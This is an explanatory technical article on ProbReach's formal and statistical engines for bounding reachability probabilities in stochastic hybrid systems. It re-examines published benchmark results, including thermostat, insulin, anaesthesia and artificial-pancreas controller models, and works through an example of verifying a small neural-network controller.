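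For the cannonball with random speed and angle, the highest probability is 0.6962, at K = 0.9. One search drew 26 values of K in two rounds, four of them outside the permitted range. It returned K = 0.893 with an interval from 0.6824 to 0.6924, which contains the probability at that K, 0.6868, but not the maximum. The confidence applies only to the K that the search found, so another value may give a higher probability.

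Doubling the number of values per round gave a slightly poorer result, K = 0.884, which Shmarov calls counter-intuitive. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, because the search could stop once the variance fell to 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1, and the range of K is only 0.4 wide. But a stricter rule did not help in a search for the minimum, which is at K = 0.5. With Beta distributions, which produce only values within the range, reducing the final variance to 0.000001 increased the number of rounds from two to four but moved the result from 0.522 to 0.528. A normal distribution came closer, at 0.504. Shmarov suggests that Beta distributions rarely produce values near the edge of the range, where this minimum lies.

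A narrow range of unsafe values is even harder to find by sampling. If the system failed only for K within an interval 0.001 wide, 22 values drawn uniformly at random from the full range would have about a 5% chance of including one in that interval. The formal engine would not miss the interval, because its boxes cover every value of K.

Selecting the highest estimate can also bias the result, since it favours values of K whose draws happened to include too many hits. Testing the selected value again with fresh draws would remove this bias, but the search could still have missed a worse value.

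### Points that are more evenly spread

Random draws cluster and leave gaps. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods instead use a deterministic sequence of points, such as the Sobol sequence, that fills the parameter space more evenly. When K is uniformly distributed, 1,000 evenly spaced values give the reachability probability to within 0.001, while 1,000 random draws typically miss it by about 0.015. In favourable cases, the quasi-Monte Carlo error shrinks roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random draws.

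It is hard to know how large the error is in a particular case. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds it by the unevenness of the points multiplied by the variation of the function, a measure of how much the function goes up and down. Vasileva and Zuliani (2018), in *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability*, consider this impractical because the variation is hard to compute. For reachability with two or more random parameters, the inequality usually gives no finite bound, because the indicator function jumps between 0 and 1 along a slanted or curved boundary, which makes its variation infinite.

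All the points are shifted by the same random amount, wrapping around at the edges of the parameter space. Ten different shifts give ten independent estimates, and their spread indicates the error.

In Vasileva and Zuliani's tests on five models, quasi-Monte Carlo generally had a smaller error than ordinary Monte Carlo. For one model of a car collision, the error of ordinary Monte Carlo still reached 0.005 at close to 10,000 draws. They concluded in 2018 that confidence intervals based on ordinary Monte Carlo should not be trusted. In their later version, *An Evaluation of Estimation Techniques for Probabilistic Verification*, they advise only that the estimates be used with care. The milder conclusion fits the evidence better. The collision model's probability is about 0.21, so a typical error at 10,000 draws is 0.004, and a 99% interval extends about 0.0105 to either side, which is roughly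 twice the observed error of 0.005.

Using quasi-random points did not reduce the number of samples much. For a simple model with a probability of 0.1, the Bayesian method needed 24,252 random draws to produce a 99% interval of width 0.01, while the standard interval with quasi-random points needed 24,025. The usual formula for independent draws gives about 23,900, so the standard interval took about as many quasi-random points as it would have taken random draws, even if the actual error was already much smaller.

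### Intervals near 0 and 1

The standard interval extends q·s/√n on each side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the results. It breaks down when every draw is a miss, because s is then 0 and the interval has no width, even if n is small. This case matters most for a system that rarely fails.

Vasileva and Zuliani propose replacing s with 1/n² when all the results agree. In a test with a true probability of 0.0000004, their modified method used 96 samples, while the Bayesian method used 2,590. The modified interval ran from 0 to 0.005. The arcsine interval, an alternative, ran from 0.00131 to 0.00959 and missed the true value.

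A single run of 96 random draws without a hit is weak evidence for an upper limit of 0.005. Vasileva (2020), in *An evaluation of approximate probabilistic reachability techniques for stochastic parametric hybrid systems*, mentions the "rule of three", by which N draws without a hit justify an upper limit of 3/N, usually at 95% confidence. For 96 draws, the limit is 0.031, about six times as high. However, the published counts are averages over ten runs, and about 960 draws in total would support a limit of 0.005.

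The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer here because, for a fixed number of draws, its coverage never falls below the stated confidence. Vasileva and Zuliani describe it but leave it out of their experiments because it is similar to the Bayesian interval.

### Fitting a curve to the probability

The cross-entropy search returns a single value of a nondeterministic parameter. Vasileva instead estimates the reachability probability over the parameter's whole range using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at nearby points are strongly correlated. ProbReach tests a limited number of parameter values with a few draws each, and the Gaussian process uses the results to estimate the probability everywhere in between, with a confidence interval at each point.

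A Gaussian process can take any real value, so Vasileva transforms it to stay between 0 and 1. The observations are hits and misses instead of exact probabilities, so the posterior has no simple formula, and Vasileva approximates it with an algorithm called expectation propagation. In Vasileva's experiments, the method needed 3 to 135 times fewer draws than standard statistical model checking because each draw also provides information about neighbouring values.

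This works only if neighbouring parameter values give similar probabilities. Vasileva proves that the probability is a smooth function of the nondeterministic parameters if the goal set does not depend on them and they affect only the distributions of the random parameters, and do so smoothly. For example, if a cannonball is launched at 45 degrees with K fixed at 0.9, and its launch speed has a standard deviation of 3 and a mean known only to lie between 24 and 26, the probability rises smoothly from about 0.60 to 0.82 as the mean increases.

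The theorem does not cover a nondeterministic K, because K changes which speeds carry the ball past 100. The probability may still be smooth. But in the model with a fixed speed and a random angle, it jumps, and a smooth curve would give wrong values around the jump. Vasileva gives a similar counterexample, in which the probability drops from 0.36 to 0 when the parameter passes 0.8.

Vasileva also combines Gaussian processes with the formal engine. In one example, the engine computes probability enclosures at 11 parameter values, and the method then fits one curve to their upper ends and another to their lower ends. The confidence bands around the two curves form the final range. The enclosures are guaranteed at the 11 values, but between them the range depends on assumed smoothness and could miss a narrow peak.

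### When sampling is cheaper

For an interval of width e, the number of draws is proportional to 1/e², whereas the number of undecided boxes grows like e^−(n−1) for n parameters. The two grow equally fast when n is 3. The table gives the order of magnitude for boxes and the largest Bayesian count at 99% confidence, ignoring undecided draws:

| | Width 0.01 | Width 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 2 parameters | 100 | 1,000 |
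| Boxes, 3 parameters | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Boxes, 4 parameters | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Draws, any number of random parameters | 66,000 | 6.6 million |

By these counts, the formal engine needs fewer tests than sampling with up to three parameters, and more with four or more. Sampling may take less work even with fewer than four, because a draw is usually easier to test than a box. To test a box, the solver must consider every combination of parameter values in it, while a draw fixes those values and leaves only the time variables open. For the cannonball formula with one varying parameter, fixing the parameter reduces the worst-case estimate at δ = 0.001 from a billion solver boxes to a million. Sampling also needs almost no memory, since the engine only keeps count of the results.

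The vehicle in gusty wind is an extreme case, with 100 random parameters. That is too many for the formal engine, but sampling would need at most about 66,000 draws for a confidence interval of width 0.01. Each test would still have to follow the vehicle through all 100 steps. Nondeterministic parameters also remain a problem, because a search over many of them may require testing more values.

The formal engine is better suited to rare events if there are few parameters. Using their Hoeffding formula, Shmarov and Zuliani calculate that an interval of width 10⁻⁹ with 99.999% confidence would require 2.3 × 10¹⁹ draws. Even the Bayesian method would need about 8 trillion if the true probability were one in ten million. With one random parameter and a single threshold, the formal engine can reach a similar width in about thirty splits, if the solver can decide such small boxes. Importance sampling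 can reduce the number of draws by choosing dangerous values more often and giving them less weight, but the statistical engine in Shmarov's thesis does not include it.

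## What the published experiments show

The cannonball results are easy to check by hand. In 2015, Shmarov and Zuliani published a wider set of benchmarks, from another bouncing ball to a model of a diabetic patient that uses eight differential equations.

### Benchmarks with one random parameter

Each of these models has a single, normally distributed random parameter. For the bouncing ball, it is the launch speed, with a mean of 20. The ball keeps 0.9 of its speed at each bounce, and ProbReach computes the probability that it travels 100 or more. For the thermostats, the random parameter is the starting temperature, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1. ProbReach computes the probability that the temperature is between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees at a given moment of the heating phase. The four-mode thermostat waits 0.1 time units before it switches.

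These models have closed-form solutions, so the table can set the exact probability beside each published interval. The times are for one processor core.

| Model | Jumps | ProbReach's interval | Exact value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 0.0000821757 to 0.0000821762 | 0.0000821759 | 64 |
| Ball | 1 | 0.1379483631 to 0.1379483641 | 0.1379456 | 192 |
| Ball | 2 | 0.50868960502 to 0.50868960601 | 0.5086952 | 927 |
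| Ball | 3 | 0.7387674005 to 0.7387674013 | 0.7387691 | 3,806 |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 0.6 | 1 | 0.006678444555 to 0.0066784456 | 0.0066795 | 71 |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 1.8 | 5 | 0.0026170599 to 0.0026170609 | 0.0026167 | 213 |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 2.4 | 7 | 0.0015794358 to 0.0015794368 | 0.0015792 | 364 |
| Four-mode thermostat, time 0.6 | 2 | 0 to 8.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 52 |
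| Four-mode thermostat, time 1.7 | 6 | 9.440 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.519 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.505 × 10⁻⁸ | 268 |
| Four-mode thermostat, time 1.8 | 6 | 0.0039559433 to 0.0039559442 | 0.0039551 | 578 |

The exact values for the ball are based on a standard deviation of 3. The paper gives a variance of 1, but the published probabilities don't fit that variance.

ProbReach computed intervals about a billionth wide within minutes for most of these models. However, seven of the ten intervals do not contain the exact value, a problem discussed below with the other checks.

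Two further benchmarks have harder dynamics. In one, a ball falls from a random height onto a platform with a spring and a damper, and ProbReach computes the probability that it rebounds to a height of 7. ProbReach took 70 seconds to bound this probability between 0.199 and 0.207, and 8,332 seconds to compute an interval less than a billionth wide, around 0.204903022.

In the insulin-glucose model, a patient eats, the glucose level rises to 10, and a pump then increases the insulin supply. The random parameter is the starting value of a variable that describes how insulin acts on the body. The region to be reached is desirable here, since ProbReach computes the probability that glucose returns to normal within 60 minutes of the pump's response. The interval for this probability runs from 0.999657 to 0.999712, a width of 0.000055. Computing it took about 3.5 million seconds (40 days) on one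 core and just under six days on 24 cores.

Most of this time went into the first rough answer, an interval of width 0.0053, which took 2.8 million seconds. Making the interval about a hundred times narrower added only 25% to that time. The differential equations, not the number of splits, account for most of the computing time here.

### How much sampling would really cost

Shmarov and Zuliani conclude from the thermostat experiment that ProbReach can be very efficient for rare events. It enclosed a probability of about one in ten million in 268 seconds. Their Hoeffding formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁹ samples for a 99.999% confidence interval of width 10⁻⁹, which would take about 100,000 years at the speed of their own simulation.

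That formula does not account for how little the results vary when nearly every draw is a miss. Using the normal approximation and the true variance, about 7.4 × 10¹² draws are enough, which is three million times fewer and would take about 12 days on one core. ProbReach is still roughly 4,000 times faster, and its interval is meant to be guaranteed.

The simulation Shmarov and Zuliani ran was also more informative than they reported. It made 230 billion draws, and its estimate of 9.438 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to about 21,700 hits. Hoeffding's bound gives an interval from 0 to 5.09 × 10⁻⁶. At the same confidence, the normal approximation gives an interval from 9.16 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.72 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 900 times narrower.

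For the same thermostat at time 0.6, the simulation produced no hits. With that many draws, this gives an upper limit of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ on the probability at 99.999% confidence, which is below ProbReach's 8.55 × 10⁻¹¹. But ProbReach took 52 seconds, while the simulation took about nine hours.

For the insulin model, Shmarov and Zuliani estimate that sampling would take 2.3 billion seconds to reach an interval width of 0.0001 at 99.9% confidence, compared with 3.5 million for ProbReach. But their estimate uses too large a variance. A probability near 0.9997 has a small variance, so about 1.4 million draws should be enough. At about 0.6 seconds per draw, as in their simulations, sampling would take around 800,000 seconds. That would make it about four times faster than ProbReach, but with a statistical guarantee instead of a formal one.

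ProbReach has an advantage for rare events in the thermostat model, which has one random parameter and simple equations. The benchmarks do not show that this advantage holds for equations as hard as the insulin model's.

### What a nondeterministic parameter adds

In their 2014 paper, Shmarov and Zuliani ran two medical models both with and without a nondeterministic parameter. The starvation model tracks fat, muscle and ketone bodies during a fast, and they used it to study whether muscle mass falls by 40% within 25 days. In the prostate cancer model, treatment switches on and off according to the level of a marker in the blood, and they studied whether the cancer relapses within 100 days. Each model has one normally distributed random parameter. A second parameter is nondeterministic in one version of each model. In the other version, it is random with four possible values in the starvation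 model and fixed in the cancer model.

| Model | Second parameter | Interval | Width | Seconds on 24 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | random | 0.92456 to 0.92524 | 0.0007 | 23 |
| Starvation | nondeterministic | 0.92194 to 0.92619 | 0.0042 | 1,152 |
| Prostate cancer | fixed | 0.47381 to 0.47441 | 0.0006 | 737 |
| Prostate cancer | nondeterministic | 0.47255 to 0.47432 | 0.0018 | 89,925 |

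The nondeterministic parameter made the starvation interval about six times wider and the cancer interval about three times wider. It also multiplied the computing time by 50 for the starvation model and by 122 for the cancer model. Part of the cancer model's increase in computing time comes from a finer setting for the smallest box.

The results for the two versions agree. In the cancer model, the fixed value is one end of the nondeterministic range, so the reachability probability at that value must lie in both intervals, and the intervals do overlap.

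A wide interval can come from the model itself, even when the calculation is accurate. In another version of the bouncing ball, the ball starts anywhere between −5 and 5, gravity is between 9.8 and 9.81, and the launch angle is random. For one bounce, ProbReach returned an interval from 0.0647 to 0.1294. With a standard deviation of 3 for the speed, the closed-form solution gives probabilities from 0.0648 to 0.1292 across those ranges, so nearly all of the interval's width comes from the model.

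### The check against Monte Carlo

Shmarov and Zuliani simulated each model in MATLAB to test ProbReach. In the 2014 paper, they state that every Monte Carlo interval contains ProbReach's enclosure, and they take this to confirm that the algorithms and code are correct.

In the car collision model, one car overtakes another, returns to the lane and brakes. The driver of the overtaken car reacts after one second and brakes with a random deceleration. ProbReach put the probability of a collision between 0.5063922 and 0.5072291. The Monte Carlo interval, from 0.496629 to 0.506629, overlaps this range but does not contain it.

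The Monte Carlo estimate, 0.501629, lies about 2.9 standard errors below ProbReach's interval. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 260 comparisons. The MATLAB simulation may have been inaccurate. ProbReach may also have been wrong, since the 2014 miss formula could place a mixed box inside the goal set, which would shift the interval upwards. Shmarov's thesis uses the collision model again but with different parameters, so its results don't show what caused the gap.

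Even when the Monte Carlo interval covers ProbReach's enclosure, this is weak evidence that the enclosure is correct. The 2015 simulations of the ball and the thermostats have intervals 0.00001 wide, about 10,000 times wider than most of ProbReach's, so an enclosure can miss the true value by several thousand times its own width and still lie inside the Monte Carlo interval.

This happened in seven rows of the first table, with errors from about 0.0000002 to 0.000006. For the two-mode thermostat at time 0.6, the Monte Carlo estimate is 0.006679496, which agrees with the exact value and lies six standard errors from ProbReach's interval. The estimate was therefore precise enough to reveal the error, but the simulation's reported interval was too wide to show it.

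These enclosures do not contain the probabilities they are meant to contain, though errors this small would rarely matter to an engineer. For the ball with one bounce, the error is equivalent to misplacing the critical launch speed by about 0.00004. The cause could be numerical error in the solver, a fault in ProbReach's own code, or model files that differ slightly from the published descriptions. Until someone finds the cause, readers can trust only about the first five decimal places of these results.

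The insulin model shows a similar disagreement. The larger simulation's interval starts at 0.99706. Adding the half-width of 0.0025 gives an estimate of 0.99956, which means that glucose did not return to normal in time in about 162 of 368,416 patients. According to ProbReach's interval, the expected number is at most 126. The difference is again about three standard errors.

### Anaesthesia and psoriasis

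Shmarov's thesis applies both engines to larger models, including one of how an anaesthetic spreads through the body. The infusion rate changes by a random amount at the start and then every 15 minutes, which gives four random parameters and three jumps. The unsafe region consists of drug concentrations that are too high or too low.

The formal engine failed to compute an interval of width 0.01 within 360 hours, by which time it was using almost 10 gigabytes of memory. With a target width of 0.05, it returned an interval from 0.0098 to 0.0423 after 80,823 seconds. The statistical engine was about 200 times faster, taking 407 seconds to produce a narrower 99% confidence interval, from 0.0138 to 0.0238.

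These probabilities hold only for the exact constants in the model. Shmarov then let ten of the constants vary over small ranges, such as a body mass between 30 and 40 instead of exactly 35. The statistical engine's search found a combination with a probability between 0.208 and 0.218, roughly ten times higher. A guaranteed interval for the average patient may therefore be far from the probability for a particular patient.

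The second model describes ultraviolet treatment for psoriasis, in which 48 hours of irradiation alternate with 8 hours of rest. The irradiation strength is random, and the strength of the diseased stem cells is nondeterministic. The question is whether the disease returns within 2,000 days of the last session of five treatment cycles.

The formal engine divided the range of the nondeterministic parameter into 32 parts and computed an interval containing the probability of relapse for each, which took a total of 251,380 seconds. The probability rises from nearly 0 at one end of the range to nearly 1 well before the other end. The statistical engine took a quarter of the time to find a minimum between 0 and 0.054 and a maximum between 0.946 and 1. Only the formal engine showed where in the range the treatment stops working, because the statistical engine returned just the minimum and maximum.

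The search can also fail to find the minimum or maximum probability. In a simple test model, the probability reaches 1 at both ends of the nondeterministic range. One search for the maximum returned an interval from 0.944 to 0.954, and another returned 0.884 to 0.894. Each interval is correct for the parameter value that search found, but neither contains the maximum.

The formal engine's settings also strongly affect its running time. For a collision model with two random parameters and one nondeterministic parameter, making δ ten times smaller narrowed the intervals by a factor of almost three but raised the running time from 1,080 to 128,220 seconds.

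### Designing a controller for an artificial pancreas

Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, used ProbReach to design and check a controller for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and adjusts an insulin pump. The controller is a common type called PID (proportional, integral and derivative). It computes the dose using the current distance from the target glucose level, the sum of past distances, and the rate at which the distance is changing. Each of these three quantities has a weight, called a gain, and the design problem is to choose the gains.

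The model covers one day with three meals. Its five random parameters are the three meal sizes and the two waiting times between meals. The gains are nondeterministic parameters, and the statistical engine searches for values that minimize the probability that glucose leaves the range from 4 to 16 mmol/L.

With only a constant background dose of insulin, the 99% confidence interval for this probability is 0.973 to 1. The controller designed purely for safety lowered it to between 0.196 and 0.246, and Shmarov later narrowed the interval to 0.207 to 0.217. The search for the gains took 92,999 seconds, and computing the narrower interval took another 180,484 seconds. During the search, the confidence intervals were 0.1 wide, which is too wide to distinguish controllers whose probabilities differ by a few hundredths, so there may well be a safer controller.

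The one-in-five chance of failure per day includes any excursion from the glucose range, however short. Shmarov and colleagues also simulated 1,000 days for each of four controllers. Glucose rose above the range on 17% to 22% of the days, for at most 0.45% of the time on average. It never fell below 4, which would be more dangerous.

The other three controllers also had to meet limits on how far and how long glucose strays from its target. Their intervals for the probability of failure are higher, reaching [0.971, 1] for the controller with the strictest limits. In simulation, that controller broke a performance limit every day, so its interval reflects unattainable limits more than a danger to the patient.

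Shmarov and colleagues used the formal engine, without random parameters, to compute the largest single meal that keeps glucose in the range for the next 12 hours. The limit is about 88 grams of carbohydrate with any of the four controllers and 69 grams without one. They use this limit to explain the remaining failures, because the second meal of the day averages 90 grams. More than half of the second meals exceed 88 grams, but the safest controller fails on only about a fifth of the days, so this can't be the whole explanation. The limit applies to a patient whose glucose starts at its resting level, and by the second meal the controller is already supplying extra insulin. Shmarov notes in the thesis that the same controllers can handle a larger second meal.

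### Digital controllers with noisy sensors

The 2017 controllers read the glucose level continuously and without error. Real devices measure it at intervals. Modelling this adds a jump for each measurement, which Shmarov and colleagues considered impractical at the time.

*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that reduces the computation needed. It uses a fast, approximate simulator to search for promising controller gains, then checks only the best candidate with ProbReach's statistical engine. If the confidence intervals from the simulator and ProbReach differ too much, the algorithm makes the simulator more precise and searches again.

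Their pancreas model takes a noisy measurement every five minutes for 24 hours. That adds 288 random values to the five for the meals, far more than the formal engine could handle. The requirement is stricter than in 2017 because glucose must end the day within 0.25 mmol/L of its target. For the full PID controller, the 99% confidence interval for the probability of meeting the requirement is 0.942 to 0.992. The goal was a probability of at least 0.95, so it remains unclear whether the controller achieves it. The whole process took 2,100 minutes of computing time. The largest meal in this model averages 70 grams instead of 90, so the higher safety figure is not evidence that digital control is better than continuous control.

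A second application controls the mixture of air and fuel in a car engine. With only the proportional term, the controller met its requirement with a probability between 0.783 and 0.834. Adding the integral term raised this range to between 0.954 and 1, and adding the derivative term raised the lower bound only slightly, to 0.963.

Shmarov and colleagues assign 99% confidence to the controller that the algorithm returns. But the algorithm may check several candidates and keep the one with the best interval, which introduces the same selection bias as the search for the most dangerous K. If it checks three candidates, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as 3%.

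## What a probability interval could say about a loop with a learned component

The controllers that Shmarov and colleagues designed with ProbReach have at most three gains. A neural network could do the same job, reading the machine's state and returning a control signal, but its behaviour would depend on hundreds or thousands of fitted numbers, called weights. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that the output of such a network is hard to predict, and that simulations cannot guarantee it will perform safely in every scenario. They look for guarantees by another method. ProbReach's formal engine could in principle supply one too, since its proofs allow a network in the loop, but there appears to be no published case of this use.

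### Why a network fits the theory

The proofs do not depend on where a control law comes from. Shmarov requires the differential equations to be Lipschitz-continuous and the functions in the jumps and resets to be computable, which means that a program can approximate their values to any precision.

A network built from tanh neurons meets both conditions. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A program can compute each of these steps, and therefore the whole network, to any precision. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the network's output changes at a limited rate as its inputs change. ProbReach's intervals are therefore sound for a loop with such a network if the rest of the model also meets the conditions.

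The weights are constants after training, so they add no dimensions to the parameter box. A loop with a million weights and one random parameter has only one range to split.

Many networks instead use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is computable and Lipschitz-continuous, so the theory covers it too, but it has no derivative at 0, which causes trouble in practice. According to slides by Zufferey (2016), dReal uses a library called CAPD, whose methods for enclosing the solutions of differential equations rely on derivatives. A modeller could use a separate mode for each side of 0, but 20 ReLU neurons might then need up to 2²⁰ modes, or about a million.

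The corner matters less if the controller takes readings at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. The network then appears only in the resets, and the control signal enters the differential equations as a constant. But each reading after the first adds one jump.

The size of the network also affects how tightly a solver can bound its output. Suppose a system changes at the rate 1.98x − 2·tanh(x), with x between 1 and 2. The true rate then lies between 0.457 and 2.032, but simple interval arithmetic, which bounds the two terms separately, gives 0.052 to 2.437. In a large network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. Smaller boxes and shorter time steps reduce it but take more computation. Without experiments, nobody knows how large a network ProbReach could handle.

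### The state of the software

ProbReach is free and its code is public. In November 2024, the dReal project's GitHub page listed ProbReach as last updated on 30 October 2024. A third-party copy of the code, cogpy's *probreacog*, documents six ProbReach programs: the formal engine, the statistical engine, the controller search, the Gaussian process method, a simulator and a translator to the modelling software Simulink. Shmarov's thesis had left the simulator and the translator to future work.

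None of the six is described as a tool for importing a trained network. A user would have to write the network into the model file as a formula. Shmarov's file format accepts macros, so a script could generate one macro for each neuron. Tanh needs only the exponential function, because tanh(x) = 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1).

The solver is a bigger obstacle. According to Shmarov's thesis, ProbReach passes differential equations to dReal in an extended input format. The thesis does not specify which version of dReal is needed, but Zufferey's slides describe such a format for dReal 3. The dReal project now directs users of version 3 to version 4, and Gao and colleagues' guide to version 4 does not mention differential equations. Anyone trying ProbReach on a neural loop will therefore probably need the older version or the other supported solver, iSAT-ODE.

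Version 4 may itself be receiving little maintenance. Its installation guide covers Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 and macOS 11 to 13, all several years old. In June 2025, an online catalogue of solvers listed Gao and colleagues' dReal as not maintained, although the catalogue is a secondhand source.

### A controller with one neuron

A very small network is enough to show what ProbReach would compute. Let x be the distance of some machine from its resting point. Left alone, the machine drifts away at the rate θx, and a controller pushes it back with a force of 2·tanh(x):

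dx/dt = θx − 2·tanh(x), with x(0) = 1

The controller is a network with a single tanh neuron, with input weight 1 and output weight −2. The state is unsafe if x is 2 or more, and the question is whether x reaches 2 within one time unit. The drift rate θ varies from machine to machine, following a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2.

A larger θ always makes x grow faster, so the goal set consists of all values of θ above some threshold. If x is growing, the time it takes to get from 1 to 2 is

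∫₁² dx / (θx − 2·tanh(x))

Numerical integration shows that this equals 1 when θ is about 1.9828. That is 2.414 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it with probability 0.0079.

The system never jumps, so existing solvers can check the miss formula directly. The formal engine can make the interval as narrow as the user likes, because x peaks at exactly 2 only when θ is at the threshold.

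Suppose the engine starts with θ between 0.5 and 2.5, which leaves out a probability of 0.0000006, and the solver raises no false alarms. After ten splits, the engine has tested 21 boxes, and the only undecided one runs from 1.98242 to 1.98438. The probability enclosure is then 0.00772 to 0.00793. The statistical engine's Bayesian method would need around five million draws to produce a 99% confidence interval of about the same width.

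If the controller is digital, reading x every 0.1 time units and holding its output in between, it reacts to a value that is slightly out of date. The threshold then falls to about 1.967 and the probability rises to 0.0098. A modeller who treated the digital network as continuous would get a narrow interval that is correct for the continuous system, but would underestimate the digital system's risk by about a fifth.

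### More than yes or no

A yes-or-no check of the same loop, with θ anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5, can only return "delta-sat". Shmarov and Zuliani note that the solver also returns a witness, which is a set of variable values that satisfies the weakened formula. The witness might be θ = 2.4, even though a value that high or higher occurs only about three times in a million.

The probability is more useful for comparing designs. With no controller, x would pass 2 in time whenever θ is above 0.693, which has a probability of 0.99997. The neuron reduces this to 0.0079. Increasing its output weight from 2 to 2.2 raises the threshold for θ to about 2.116 and reduces the probability to 0.0010. A yes-or-no check over the full range of θ would give the same answer for all three designs.

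An enclosure can also show whether a design meets a numerical requirement. The loop with an output weight of 2 passes if the requirement allows a failure probability of 1%, because 0.00793 is below 0.01, but fails if it allows only 0.5%, because the lower end of the enclosure is above 0.005.

Yes-or-no checks are still better when nobody can justify a distribution for θ. For example, the solver could prove that no θ between 0.5 and 1.9 leads to the unsafe region, which would hold however θ is distributed within that range. An engineer could then measure θ on each machine and reject those above 1.9 without knowing how common they are.

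### Which kinds of randomness fit

The drift rate θ is easy for ProbReach to handle because it stays constant during a run. A robot's mass and the friction in a joint are also easy to handle, provided they don't change noticeably during a run. The modeller can measure such quantities on many machines and fit a distribution to the measurements.

A constant sensor error can be modelled this way too. Suppose the sensor in the example always reads 0.1 too low, so the controller applies a force of 2·tanh(x − 0.1). The threshold falls to 1.934 and the probability nearly doubles, to 0.015. If the error varies from sensor to sensor, it becomes a second random parameter, which the formal engine can still handle.

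Noise that changes with every reading is much harder to handle. If the digital version of the example takes ten noisy readings, the model has ten random parameters in addition to θ. By the earlier estimate, computing an interval of width 0.001 could leave on the order of 10³⁰ boxes undecided, so only the statistical engine would be practical.

Research on neural controllers often uses this kind of noise. In *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider a robot with a ReLU controller and add a new normally distributed disturbance at every time step. They want to know the probability that the robot is in an unsafe state after k steps.

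Sun and colleagues use the disturbance to represent both natural disturbances and errors in the model. But if the robot's mass is wrong in the model, the error is the same at every step, like the drift from the vehicle's misaligned wheel. A single random parameter would represent such an error better and would also suit ProbReach.

Even a small greyscale camera image, at 28 by 28 pixels, has 784 brightness values, far too many for the formal engine. These values are not independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of images a camera will record on the road, either. The modeller could instead describe the scene by a few quantities, such as the car's position and the angle of the sun, and compute the image from them. The guarantee would then depend on how closely the computed images resemble real ones, and the solver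 would have to handle the formulas that generate the images as well as the network.

Training is random too, because it usually starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently. This randomness matters when predicting how safe the next network from the same training process will be. It does not affect the failure probability of a network already in use, since its weights no longer change.

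The distribution of trained weights has no usable formula, and it has as many dimensions as the network has weights. A developer could train 20 networks and compute an enclosure of the failure probability for each. ProbReach could also treat the choice among the 20 as a discrete random parameter and enclose their average failure probability. Both guarantees would cover only those 20 networks.

### If the assumed distribution is wrong

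Even a parameter that fits the model class needs a distribution, and that distribution will be at least slightly wrong. We can bound the effect of this error. Let P be the assumed distribution of the random parameters and Q the true one. Suppose their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at most t.

The goal set G is the same for both distributions, so P(G) and Q(G) differ by at most t. If ProbReach has shown that P(G) lies between a and b, then

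a − t ≤ Q(G) ≤ b + t

The enclosure [a, b] therefore becomes [a − t, b + t], limited to the range 0 to 1. With nondeterministic parameters, the same argument applies to each of their values separately.

For the loop with one neuron, t = 0.01 turns the enclosure of 0.00772 to 0.00793 into a range from 0 to 0.0179. This range is about 85 times as wide as the enclosure, and it no longer shows that the loop meets the 1% limit. More splitting would not help, because even the exact probability would give practically the same range. The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about Q, because Q might differ from P by moving a probability of 0.01 from safe values of θ to unsafe ones.

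The effect is smaller if θ is normally distributed and only its mean or standard deviation is slightly off. A mean of 1.505 instead of 1.5 gives a distance of 0.01 and raises the failure probability only to 0.0084. A standard deviation of 0.204 instead of 0.2 also gives a distance of about 0.01 and raises the probability to 0.0090.

Knowing the mean of θ this precisely takes a lot of data, though. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, so getting it down to 0.005 takes 1,600 measurements. With only 16, the standard error is 0.05. As the mean goes from 1.45 to 1.55, the failure probability rises from 0.0039 to 0.0152.

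ProbReach can account for this kind of uncertainty. The modeller writes θ as μ + 0.2Z, where Z is a standard normal random parameter and μ is a nondeterministic parameter between 1.45 and 1.55. The enclosures for small ranges of μ show how the failure probability depends on the mean, which is more informative than a single narrow interval for μ = 1.5.

The modeller can avoid assuming a normal distribution in this example. The loop fails exactly when θ is above a threshold, so the modeller needs only the share of machines above that value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in estimating such shares for all thresholds at once. About 26,500 independent measurements are enough to estimate them to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. With several random parameters, the goal set usually has a more complicated shape, and this method no longer applies directly.

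The rarer the failure, the more accurately the modeller must know the distribution. To show by the total variation bound that a failure probability is below one in a million, the modeller would have to know the distribution to within less than one in a million, and hardly any physical quantity has enough data for that. The formal engine is well suited to rare events, but the accuracy of the probabilities it computes for them depends most on how well the assumed distribution describes the tails.

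### Errors in the network and the time limit

The enclosure also relies on the control law being exact. The formula uses real numbers, while a network on a small processor may round its weights and outputs heavily. If rounding changes the control signal in the example by up to 0.01, the worst case is that the push is always 0.01 too weak. The threshold then falls to about 1.975, and the failure probability rises from 0.0079 to 0.0088, an increase of about four times the width of the enclosure after ten splits. The modeller can allow for this by subtracting 0.01 from the controller's push in the formula, but only if 0.01 is a proven bound on the rounding error.

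The time limit matters far more. Without it, x eventually passes 2 whenever the drift is stronger than the controller at the start. This happens when θ is above 2·tanh(1), or about 1.523, which is barely above the mean of 1.5. Removing the limit therefore raises the failure probability from 0.0079 within one time unit to 0.454.

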